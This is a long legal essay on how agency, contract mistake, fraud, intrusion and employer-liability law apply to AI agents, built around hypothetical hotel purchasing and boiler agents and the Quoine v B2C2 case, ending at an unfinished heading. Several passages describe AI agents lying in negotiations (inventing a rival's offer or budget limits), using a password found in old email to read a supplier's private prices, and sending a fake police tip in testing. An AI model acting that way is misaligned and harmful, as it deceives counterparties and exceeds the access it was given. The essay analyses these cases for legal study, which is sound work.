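A seller often can't tell whether a person or a program filled in its order form, but this rarely weakens its legal position. If a mill receives an order through a hotel's account, it believes that the hotel authorized the order, and the hotel's conduct produced that belief whether or not a person typed it. If the mill assumes that a purchasing manager placed the order, it may even rely on the authority such managers usually have.

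Suppose a hotel gives a shopping service's AI agent a $5,000 limit for buying towels. The agent orders them through the service's own account, and the mill doesn't know the hotel is involved. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, a hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would have expected. The hotel therefore couldn't use the limit as a defense if the agent placed an otherwise ordinary order that exceeded it.

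If the mill knows the service is buying for someone but not for whom, the agent normally becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller is unlikely to rely only on the credit of a buyer it can't identify. Software cannot be a party, so the mill would have to argue that the service itself was the hotel's agent.

### Ratification and estoppel

A principal can also adopt an unauthorized deal afterwards. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, as the American Law Institute quotes it, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then takes effect as if the agent had actual authority. The hotel could ratify the towel order by telling the mill that it accepts, or by putting the towels in its rooms once it knows the terms of the deal.

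Under the rules Singapore Law Watch describes, the hotel can ratify an unauthorized order only as a whole, so it can't keep the $7 price and reject the quantity. It must also decide within a reasonable time, so that it can't wait to see whether towel prices rise and speculate at the mill's expense. If the mill backs out, the hotel must ratify the order before it can sue, because apparent authority protects only the third party.

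The definition of ratification fits software awkwardly, because if the program is only the hotel's tool, no one else has acted and there is nothing to ratify. A court could reach the same result by treating the hotel's use of the towels as acceptance by conduct. Ratification is still one of the easier doctrines to apply to AI agents, because it depends on the principal's decision, which a person usually makes. Schneier complains that it makes no sense to let companies honor their software's statements when they want to and disavow them when they don't. Ratification already gives principals some of that choice with human agents, but only for acts that did not otherwise bind them.

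Estoppel applies when the principal never indicated that the agent had authority but is still to blame for the third party's mistake. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person is liable if he carelessly or intentionally caused someone to believe that a transaction was on his account, or knew of the belief and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed position to its detriment because of that belief. Suppose a hotel learns that a former vendor's chatbot is still offering rooms in its name and does nothing. A guest who buys a nonrefundable flight after supposedly booking a room through the chatbot could recover from the hotel, even though the hotel never told anyone that the chatbot spoke for it.

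### The missing warranty of authority

When none of these doctrines binds the principal, the third party can normally sue a human agent for breaking her implicit promise that she had authority. Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that under the Restatement, the agent is liable even if she honestly believed she had authority. Riedl and Desai add that because of this promise, third parties don't have to verify an agent's authority, and agents have a reason to stay within it.

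Suppose the purchasing manager emails a small weaver that has never dealt with the hotel. She falsely promises that she has authority to spend $7,000 and orders towels embroidered with the hotel's crest for that amount. The hotel has done nothing to make the weaver believe her, and it rejects the order. The weaver can sell the towels only as rags, for $1,000. It can sue the manager for the $6,000 difference. If the linen software had sent the same email, the weaver could not sue anyone on that promise.

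Chopra and White were probably right that third parties would lose little without this remedy. Singapore Law Watch calls it "cold comfort", since most third parties would rather enforce the contract against the principal. A weaver that knew about the limit would have no such claim against the manager either. The gap also appears only if a court applies agency law's limits on authority to software. If the court treated the software as a tool, the weaver could ordinarily enforce the order against the hotel. A court that applied the limits without the remedy would leave the weaver worse off than under either agency law as a whole or the tool view. It could avoid this by making the hotel give the warranty, but then the hotel would often pay almost as much as if the order had bound it.

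The hotel also loses a remedy when it replaces a human manager with software. If apparent authority binds the hotel to a manager's unauthorized order, it can recover its loss from her. If software placed the order, the hotel would need a claim against the vendor, because it can't recover anything from the software itself.

### The $7,000 order after three overruns

The hotel paid three earlier invoices above its limit, the largest for $5,800. Those payments were weak evidence of actual authority but are much better evidence of apparent authority. A supplier that has received three such payments without complaint can reasonably believe that the software is authorized to place orders of about that size. Even if shipping charges caused the earlier overruns, that would matter little to a mill that had never heard of the limit.

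The mill should win. The hotel would point out that $7,000 is about a fifth more than the largest earlier invoice and that 1,000 towels is two and a half times the usual quantity, but the mill had offered a lower price for a bulk order, which explains the increase. The mill would have a much harder time with an order for $50,000, because it ought to call the hotel to check an order that large.

The result would probably change if the hotel had told the mill about the limit when it opened the account. The earlier payments would then suggest that the hotel tolerated overruns of up to $800, which is a poor reason to assume that it would accept one of $2,000.

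It may also matter who paid the earlier invoices. If the AI agent both placed the orders and paid for them, the hotel could argue that the software had created its own authority. The mill would answer that the hotel gave the software access to its bank account and let the payments go out. The mill has the better argument, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for an appearance of authority by automating more of its business. But payments that nobody at the hotel knew about would be weak evidence that it ratified the orders, because a principal must know what it is ratifying.

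Suppose the hotel discovers the order at 8 a.m. and cancels it before the mill has packed anything. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, the hotel is already bound, because that section requires only a reasonable belief traceable to the hotel. The Ninth Circuit's instruction also requires the third party to have relied on the appearance of authority to its detriment, and the mill may have lost nothing by then.

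Both versions of the rule assume that someone at the mill believed the order was authorized. If the mill's software accepted the order without anyone there looking at the account or thinking about what the hotel allowed, a court would have to decide whose belief counts.

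## Knowledge, mistake and intent when no human decided

Whether the mill can enforce the hotel's $7,000 order depends partly on what the mill believed. Many other rules depend on what someone knew or meant. For example, a seller can't hold a buyer to a price it knows the buyer misread. A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Companies have no minds, so courts usually look at what the people working for them knew.

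### How a company knows things

Lawyers call this imputation. Under section 5.03 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, a principal has notice of what its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. So a warning to the purchasing manager about defective sheets counts as a warning to the hotel. Without imputation, a principal could benefit from staying ignorant. The main exception is for an agent acting against the principal, such as a manager who takes bribes from the mill.

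The rule assumes an agent who can know something. Suppose the mill emails its warning to the inbox that the hotel's linen software monitors, and the software files the message and keeps ordering the sheets. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the hotel received the message even if nobody read it, but receiving a message is different from knowing its contents. Under the Restatement, the software isn't an agent, so the hotel has no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to it.

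A court could still find that the hotel had constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in its position would have known. A company that lets letters pile up unopened can't easily rely on not having read them, and a company that leaves its inbox to software is in a similar position. Constructive knowledge would settle many disputes about warnings, but it doesn't help when a rule requires actual knowledge, as part of Singapore's law of mistake does.

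### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that no human saw until the next morning. Quoine ran an exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set those orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

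Boonen's software calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. In case there were too few, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, because without any price the program would have stopped working. The market price of an ether was about 0.04 bitcoin when things went wrong:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders.
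2. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the orders that were left.
3. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
4. The best available price was now B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

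Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms said filled orders were irreversible. Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to rely mainly on the law of mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

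Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2, holding that the two customers had not been mistaken about a contract term. The exchange's software was supposed to buy at the best available price, and it did. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about the circumstances of a contract does not make it void.

The majority also considered whose knowledge would have mattered if there had been a relevant mistake. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine wanted the court to treat the programs as legal agents and impute their "knowledge" of the price to their users. The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge instead. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so what B2C2's program did on April 19 followed from what Boonen had written earlier. The judges asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew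 or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They also took into account anything that he or anyone else running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise, a company could notice a mistake and leave its software running to exploit it.

Boonen had not done this. He had cut the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He chose it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in an unusual market, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The majority wrote that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake.

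### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening in the market would have thought. The answer was easy because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Mance objected that the majority's test requires a programmer to foresee the particular accident, or to know that only a mistake could ever lead to a trade at the price he programmed. Hardly any programmer would do either. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them don't agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He would have made the trades voidable, which lets a court protect outsiders who have bought the proceeds in good faith. B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin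 from the trades.

The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody checks the terms before a trade, so a court should not add that check for them. Quoine's carelessness did cause the loss, but Mance pointed out that B2C2's windfall would have been just as large if a mouse had eaten through a cable and nobody had been at fault. Mance has the better argument. His test judges a trade by its price and by the market on the day, as a court would if two humans had made it. The drawback is uncertainty in less extreme cases. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, but traders might disagree about one three times the market rate.

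### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

The majority's test works because somebody chose the result, which Boonen did when he typed the number 10. Nobody entered a price, a supplier or a quantity into the hotel's AI agent. The developer's engineers trained a general model and had never heard of the mill, the vendor wrote instructions about purchasing, and the head of housekeeping asked for the best price. A court would probably find that whichever of them it treated as the programmer knew nothing about the mistake. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, but this is a lesser difficulty because a vendor can reduce the randomness.

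Low and Mik, two scholars the majority quoted, had noticed this problem even with simple programs. A company that doesn't know its software has made a contract can't know that the other side was mistaken, so it would be immune from the law of mistake. The majority answered that knowledge of the type of mistake is enough. This is reasonable for Boonen, who had at least considered when his fallback price would apply. It is less useful for a language model, because the more general the software is, the less likely it is that anyone has thought about a particular type of mistake.

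Part of the majority's test still applies. The relevant knowledge is that of whoever runs the program, and the hotel runs the linen software. If the hotel tells the software to look for suppliers' pricing errors and buy before anyone corrects them, the hotel has both the knowledge and the purpose that the test requires.

Language models also produce a kind of evidence that neither the majority nor Mance had to consider. Before placing an order, the hotel's AI agent might write in its log that a price is probably an error but that its instructions are to find the best price. In a human agent's notebook, that sentence would be strong evidence of actual knowledge, which a court would impute to the hotel. Under the majority's test, it is irrelevant unless a person read it in time. A court should be careful about treating the sentence as knowledge, since a model's stated reasons can be unreliable,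 but it is good evidence that the error was obvious, which is the question under Mance's test.

### Ten-dollar towels for ten cents

Suppose a clerk at the mill mistypes a price, and the mill's website lists $10 towels at $0.10. The hotel's AI agent has instructions to get the best price and spend no more than $5,000. At 3 a.m. it orders 50,000 towels, which would normally cost $500,000, and the mill's software accepts the order. The mill has a stronger case than Quoine's customers had, because its mistake was about the price, which is a term of the contract.

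| What happened | Majority's test | Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the hotel saw the price before the software ordered | The hotel can enforce the contract | The mill can cancel |
| The hotel had set the software to hunt for pricing errors | The mill can escape | The mill can cancel |
| A hotel employee noticed the error and let the order go ahead | The mill can escape | The mill can cancel |
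| The clerk typed $7 instead of $0.10, and nobody at the hotel knew it was wrong | The hotel can enforce the contract | The hotel can enforce the contract, since $7 looks like a discount |

The tests give different results when nobody looked at the transaction, which will usually be the case with software that works at night. It is hard to justify letting the hotel keep $495,000 worth of towels it didn't pay for when any purchasing manager would have seen the error.

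An American court would probably help the mill. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously affects the exchange, and the party did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel that normally pays $10 has reason to know that a price of $0.10 is wrong, and the court doesn't have to identify a programmer.

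The same section would not help the hotel if its software misread a stock count and bought $4,000 worth of towels it didn't need. The mill would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and making the hotel pay the normal price for towels is not unconscionable.

These approaches also suggest whose belief counts when the mill's software accepts the hotel's $7,000 order. A court could ask what the mill's staff believed when they set the system to accept orders from the hotel's account, or what a reasonable supplier would have believed on seeing this order. The mill should win under either test. The second test would work better for a $50,000 order, because the staff probably never considered an order that large.

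### Fraud, intrusion and the gap argument

Mistake law can often rely on what someone should have known, but fraud and many crimes require more. Suppose the hotel's AI agent falsely tells the mill that a rival has offered towels at $8, and the mill lowers its price. Or the agent finds a password in an old email and uses it to read a supplier's private price list. A purchasing manager who knowingly did these things could be liable for fraud in the first case and guilty of computer intrusion in the second. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the main federal hacking statute punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and that software can't have the required mental state.

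Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he said, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. *Law-Following AI* (2025) also predicts that AI agents will become increasingly capable of such acts. As a recent example, Stanciuc cites Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing.

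The argument that the law has a gap goes like this:

1. Some wrongs require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge.
2. Software has no state of mind that the law recognizes, and nobody can sue or prosecute it.
3. No human had the required state of mind either. The hotel wanted cheap towels, and the vendor and the developer knew nothing about the supplier.
4. A rule that makes one party answer for another's wrong requires someone to have committed the wrong.
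5. Therefore nobody is liable for the fraud or the intrusion.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to wrongs that require intent. The supplier might still sue somebody for negligence, so Weil's statement is too broad if he meant it to cover all liability.

The third premise will often be false. If the hotel's manager wanted the price list and used the software to get it, he is as responsible as if he had sent a courier who didn't know what she was collecting. Prosecutors also tend to assume that somebody is directing the software. The trade publication Forkast criticizes a June 2026 executive order for making this assumption, since the order targets people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

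When no one directed the software, prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest to it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The linen software has no equivalent of a safety driver when it runs at 3 a.m.

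### Objective standards

When no human decided, the law could stop requiring a state of mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two methods that the law already uses for people and companies. A court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose.

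They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats understood how threatening his words were, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. That reason doesn't apply to software, which has no freedom to protect and can't be afraid to speak.

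Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation, where someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents several. A public figure who sues for defamation must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That test makes no sense for a model, so they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing and warning users. The ordinary rules would still apply to people who publish what the model wrote, and they would have a duty to check it.

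This is a sensible way to compensate victims, but it fits fraud less well. Fraud requires both intent and knowledge that the statement was false. Presuming that the linen software intended to lower the mill's price doesn't show that it knew the $8 offer was false. Asking whether the hotel was careful would turn fraud into negligence. A careless hotel could then face a finding of fraud, and perhaps punitive damages, for an untrue statement that wouldn't have been fraud if its purchasing manager had innocently repeated it.

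The argument about freedom also overlooks the small newspaper or hotel that uses the software, which would have to pay and may fear being sued. In criminal law, the proposal would go much too far if it let a court convict a hotel of hacking for configuring its software badly, but Ayres and Balkin's detailed examples, defamation and copyright, are both civil.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Gervais and Nay would keep the intent requirement but let courts infer intent from what the software does. They argue that courts can't observe a human's intent either and so infer it from conduct, especially when someone keeps pursuing a goal and changes methods after each failure.

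The researchers tested whether AI agents behave this way. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a server with a login system while they introduced missing components, permission errors and other failures. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

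The negotiations are more useful to a court because they suggest that a hotel should expect some lying if it lets software haggle. They are not strong evidence about fraud, since a made-up budget ceiling is a common bluff, while an invented offer from a rival is more serious. An AI system also built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation, with little human direction.

Persistence is not enough to prove fraud. If the linen software asks for a lower price six times, it is clearly pursuing a lower price, but the repeated requests don't show whether it had information that the rival's offer was false. A log showing that it searched for offers, found none and then cited one would be much better evidence.

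Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, list them, with the caution that they are not a recognized legal test:

- how far the system went beyond human direction;
- whether it persisted toward a goal;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
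- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the users were.

Only the first two bear directly on whether the conduct looks purposeful. The other three are reasons to hold a company liable. It is odd, for example, to treat conduct as more intentional because nobody can explain it. A court that used all five could find intent whenever it thought the defendant should be liable.

Gervais and Nay also rely on the example of companies, which can commit crimes even though they have no minds. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company, or add together what several employees knew, but in both cases people had the intent or knowledge first. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who makes a similar point about two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They all acted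 through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. The example of companies therefore shows that courts can attribute a person's intent to an organization, but not that they can find intent where no person had any.

In criminal law, Gervais and Nay are more cautious and reject the idea of guilty software. They would ask whether the people who deployed the software were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. A company that deliberately avoids testing its software could count as knowing what the tests would have shown. This answers the third premise of the gap argument well, and the answer gets stronger as companies learn more about how AI agents misbehave. If the hotel has seen its software invent rival offers and still lets it negotiate, the hotel itself may be committing fraud, because recklessness about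 the truth is generally enough.

Recklessness doesn't solve the problem of computer intrusion, however, because the federal statute requires intentional access without authorization. A hotel that knowingly took a risk with its software would still not clearly violate it. Weil's warning is most convincing here. Legislatures could create an offense of recklessly deploying dangerous software, as Gervais and Nay suggest, but a court can't substitute recklessness for the intent the current statute requires.

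### Evidence about the people behind the software

Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach called "operational agency", which uses the software's features as evidence of what humans knew and chose. The goals a system pursues stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. They then map how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm, to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

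In one of their examples, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and the programs that did the copying can't be defendants. Under this approach, a court would examine how the system came to prepare the report that way, whether it could predict the infringement, and who decided what safeguards it would have.

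In judging the hotel's intrusion, a court could ask who gave the software access to old emails, whether the software had a rule against using passwords it came across, and whether anyone had switched that rule off. If the hotel disabled the rule after the software reported that it could not see a supplier's prices, that would be strong evidence of what the hotel wanted. If the vendor never included such a rule, that would suggest the vendor was careless, but a court could infer little from it about the hotel.

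A court could wrongly treat the software's goal as a human's intent. A model may pursue low prices relentlessly because of how its developer trained it, and the hotel may not have known. The approach is fair only if each feature counts against just the people who chose it or knew about it. With that limit, it is more modest than the other proposals, because a person must still have had the state of mind the offense requires.

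It also leaves part of the gap open. If the hotel, the vendor and the developer all took sensible precautions and the software still broke into the supplier's system, the evidence would show that nobody intended the break-in. That is acceptable in a criminal case, since punishing a careful hotel for something it neither wanted nor expected would serve little purpose. But the supplier would still have lost control of its prices, and would need a civil claim that doesn't depend on intent.

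## Employer liability when the wrongdoer is not a person

A negligence claim doesn't require intent, and under respondeat superior employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence. Suppose the hotel puts a second AI agent in charge of its boilers. The agent heats the water to 70°C to kill bacteria, as a human engineer might, but leaves it that hot overnight, and a guest is badly scalded in the shower. If an engineer on the hotel's staff had done this, the hotel would have to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained him. Because the agent is software, the guest would first have to show that the doctrine applies to it.

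### What the guest would have to prove

A claim under respondeat superior requires a tort committed by an employee in the course of employment (Huberman 2021, *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*). The last requirement excludes an employee who has left his work to pursue something of his own. An engineer who forgets to turn down a boiler meets all three requirements.

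A company is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. If a hotel hires a plumbing firm and the firm's plumber scalds a guest, the guest ordinarily has to sue the firm. No test conclusively distinguishes an employee from a contractor. Canadian courts, as Huberman describes, ask whether the worker is in business on his own account. They look at how much control the employer has, who provides the equipment, whether the worker hires his own helpers, and whether he risks his own money and can make a profit. A company can still be liable for a contractor's wrongs if the work is especially dangerous or the company owes a duty it can't pass to someone else.

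On most of these factors, the boiler software resembles an employee. It has no money at risk, can't make a profit and works only for the hotel's purposes. But its vendor is in business, provides the equipment and earns a profit. If a court treats the vendor as running the boilers, the hotel has hired a contractor. The terms of the deal would probably matter, because a hotel that installs the program on its own computers and sets the temperature rules looks like an employer, while one that pays a monthly fee for someone else to keep the water hot looks more like a customer.

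### The missing wrongdoer

Before it reaches that question, a court has to find a tort. The argument that there isn't one goes as follows:

1. An employer answers only for a tort that its employee committed.
2. Only a person can commit a tort.
3. Software is not a person.
4. Therefore, when software causes harm, there is no tort for the employer to answer for.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted this argument in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. It thinks one party can be vicariously liable only for the actions of another legal person who is itself liable, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026). An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, as Slaughter and May notes in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. For example, if the engineer tells the software to hold the water at 70°C and forgets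 about it, the hotel is liable for his mistake.

Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find this guidance persuasive. According to Fountain Court, the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges.

The argument is valid and probably describes the law in most common-law courts today, but its first two premises are less secure than the taskforce's conclusion suggests.

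### Is the employer charged with the act or the liability?

The first premise is too strong if it means the employee must be personally liable. In *Broom v Morgan*, an English case from 1953, a husband and wife worked for the same employer. He left a trapdoor open and she fell through it. The law at the time didn't let her sue her husband for the injury, but the Court of Appeal still held their employer liable. Benjamin Cardozo had reached the same result in New York in 1928, when a man driving for his employer injured his wife.

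These cases help the scalded guest only a little. Both husbands had been careless, but the law protected them from being sued. The boiler software never owed the guest a duty, so it has no immunity to set aside.

Lord Denning, one of the judges in *Broom*, offered a broader theory. He thought that an employer's liability was the employer's own, because the law charges him with the employee's act and not with the employee's liability. The House of Lords rejected this view in 1956, but some scholars still defend a version of it. Huberman compares three accounts of what vicarious liability does:

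- It moves the cost of an accident to the party best able to bear it, without treating that party as a wrongdoer. He associates this account with Guido Calabresi.
- It treats employer and employee as a single actor, so that the employee's tort is simply the employer's. This is Ernest Weinrib's account.
- It attributes the employee's act to the employer as far as the victim is concerned, while the employee remains the one who did it. This is Robert Stevens's account.

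Huberman prefers the third for human employees. He notes that the second does not easily explain why an employer who has paid a victim may recover the money from the employee. If the employer were the real wrongdoer, it would be recovering damages for its own wrong.

The theory matters for software because a court can find an act more easily than a liable person. Contract law already treats the linen software's order as the hotel's own. If tort law treated the boiler software's acts the same way, the hotel itself would count as having left the water at 70°C. A court could then ask whether a reasonable hotel would do that, without having to find a second wrongdoer.

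But treating an act as the hotel's doesn't make the act careless. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and he hits a pedestrian, the driving was his act, but he wasn't negligent. Under Denning's theory, the guest wouldn't need to show that an employee was liable, but would still have to prove that something about the heating of the water fell below a standard of care. The hotel would reply that everyone it employed had been careful.

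### Can software be careless?

Huberman answers that reply by disputing the second premise. He argues that negligence depends on whether outward conduct meets an objective standard, not on the defendant's state of mind. A court could judge a machine's conduct the same way, without examining its algorithm. For example, a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision.

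He draws on an example from Ryan Abbott, another legal scholar, about three accidents with a crane:

1. A human operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passerby.
2. The operator does everything right, but the crane is defective and tips over onto a passerby.
3. A computer operates the crane, misjudges where to put the frame and drops it on a passerby.

Current law treats the third accident like the second, as a case about a defective product. Abbott thinks it has more in common with the first, because the computer took over the operator's job and made the same mistake. Jeffrey Gurney similarly proposes treating the manufacturer of a self-driving car as its driver, which would turn a complicated dispute about software defects into an ordinary negligence case.

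This approach works well for the boiler accident because people have long run boilers, and any competent engineer can tell a court that the water should have been cooler before guests showered.

Huberman admits that calling software an actor is a legal fiction. He defends it partly on practical grounds, comparing a product liability suit to playing against a chess computer by working through its code, when it would be much easier to assume that the computer is trying to win. Convenience is a good reason to want such a rule, but it doesn't by itself show that the software has done wrong. If a hotel's guard dog bites a guest, it has done something no reasonable security guard would do, but the law applies separate rules to the dog's owner instead of treating the bite as the dog's tort.

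A court could avoid the fiction by holding the hotel liable for conduct by its software that would have been a tort if an employee had done it, without calling that conduct a tort. The court would then not have to take a position on the software's status or its mind. This would still change the law, and a cautious judge might leave the change to the legislature. But the change is smaller than it first appears, because the hotel is already liable for the same conduct by an engineer, even if it had no reason to doubt that engineer.

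### Making software a person

A legislature could instead make the third premise false by granting AI systems legal personality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised this option in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that made no proposals. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission's reasons in favor included that personality could fill gaps in liability and might encourage innovation by separating developers from liability.

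The software's lack of assets would matter less here, because the employer pays under respondeat superior. But legal personality would not be enough unless the law also gave the software a duty of care toward the guest and treated the hotel as its employer. Without those rules, the guest would have a new defendant with no assets, and the companies behind it might be better protected than before. A statute that made the hotel liable for the software's mistakes would achieve the same result more simply.

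### Two proposals to treat software as staff

Anat Lior reaches a similar result by analogy in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She considers treating AI systems like products, animals, slaves or electronic persons, and concludes that they are best compared to human agents whose principals answer for them. She uses respondeat superior to argue for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI accidents. Cheong and colleagues count it as an advantage of this approach that a company would not be liable for everything its AI did, just as it isn't liable for everything an employee does.

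The analogy supports less than Lior wants, because respondeat superior still requires a tort by the employee. Making deployers pay for every accident would go further than that doctrine. Huberman calls this absolute liability and considers it foreign to tort law, so he needs a way to distinguish a machine's tortious accidents from its other accidents.

Mihailis Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that some corporate algorithms should count as employees for purposes of liability. An algorithm would qualify if the company exercised substantial control over it and derived substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for civil or criminal harm the algorithm caused, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee. He says that some corporations are already automating business functions to limit their liability.

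The hotel benefits from the boiler software and has a good deal of control over it, since it sets the temperature rules and can switch the software off. The vendor could meet the same test, because it updates the program and collects the fees. This doesn't defeat the test, since human workers can also have two employers, but the test narrows the list of defendants less than it seems to.

The proposal covers who the employer is in more detail than what counts as a wrong by the algorithm. A court that treats software "just as if" it were human may compare it with the engineer, but still needs a standard for the comparison.

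A year later, Diamantis's essay *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) set out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should satisfy, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption. He concluded that most available models do not meet them, though he was optimistic about finding a better one.

Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a post on a New York University law journal's site, objects to the employment analogy. She argues that human employees can depart from what their company intended, whereas an AI system is an extension of the company's design. Her argument is more persuasive for a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system than for the hotel, which bought its boiler software from someone else. And if the software is an extension of the company, that seems to be a reason to hold the company liable more readily.

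### Control, deterrence and the standard of care

The hotel can tell its boiler software what temperature to reach, but it can't dictate each step in the software's decisions. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI research agent that might use sources other than those its user specified. They think it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to predict how closely such a system will follow instructions.

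As with the definition of agency, the hotel's right to direct the work should be enough. The objection is stronger against a test of actual control. Such a test would create a bad incentive, because a hotel could reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

Liability can't deter software, but it can give the employer a motive to prevent accidents, which is useful only if the employer can act on it. An employer can train a careless engineer, move him to another job or dismiss him. The hotel can't retrain the model, but it can lower the maximum temperature, add an alarm or buy a different product. Liability would improve the model only indirectly, if hotels refused to buy dangerous software or made vendors promise to cover their losses. A large chain could probably negotiate such a promise, but a hotel with 40 rooms would have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

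The missing standard of care is the most serious of these objections. Courts know roughly what to expect of a surgeon or a broker because, as Cheong and colleagues explain, licensing exams, professional codes, malpractice cases and insurance have built up a shared idea of competent work. Nothing similar exists for AI agents. Benchmark scores rank models but don't define acceptable conduct. Agents are also inconsistent. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run.

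When an AI agent does a job that people used to do, a court can largely rely on the human standard of care, without first deciding what counts as a careful AI agent. If the agent operates a boiler, for example, the court can ask what a careful boiler engineer would have done. The standard still applies if the agent performs inconsistently, since an employee who usually does a job properly can still be negligent on one occasion.

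The comparison is harder when the software is safer overall but makes strange mistakes. Suppose human engineers would scald three guests in a century and the software would scald only one, in an accident that no human would have caused. The hotel should still pay for that accident, though it would argue that it shouldn't have to pay for choosing the safer option. Likewise, a driver's excellent record doesn't excuse his lapse under negligence law, and the bakery in the earlier example pays even if its driver's record is spotless. The hotel still benefits from the software's better record, because it pays for one accident instead of three.

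Some jobs have no human equivalent, such as adjusting hundreds of valves every second in response to thousands of readings. A court would have to compare software that does such a job with other software, which would require the expensive technical evidence that Huberman hoped to avoid.

### England, Germany and the European Union

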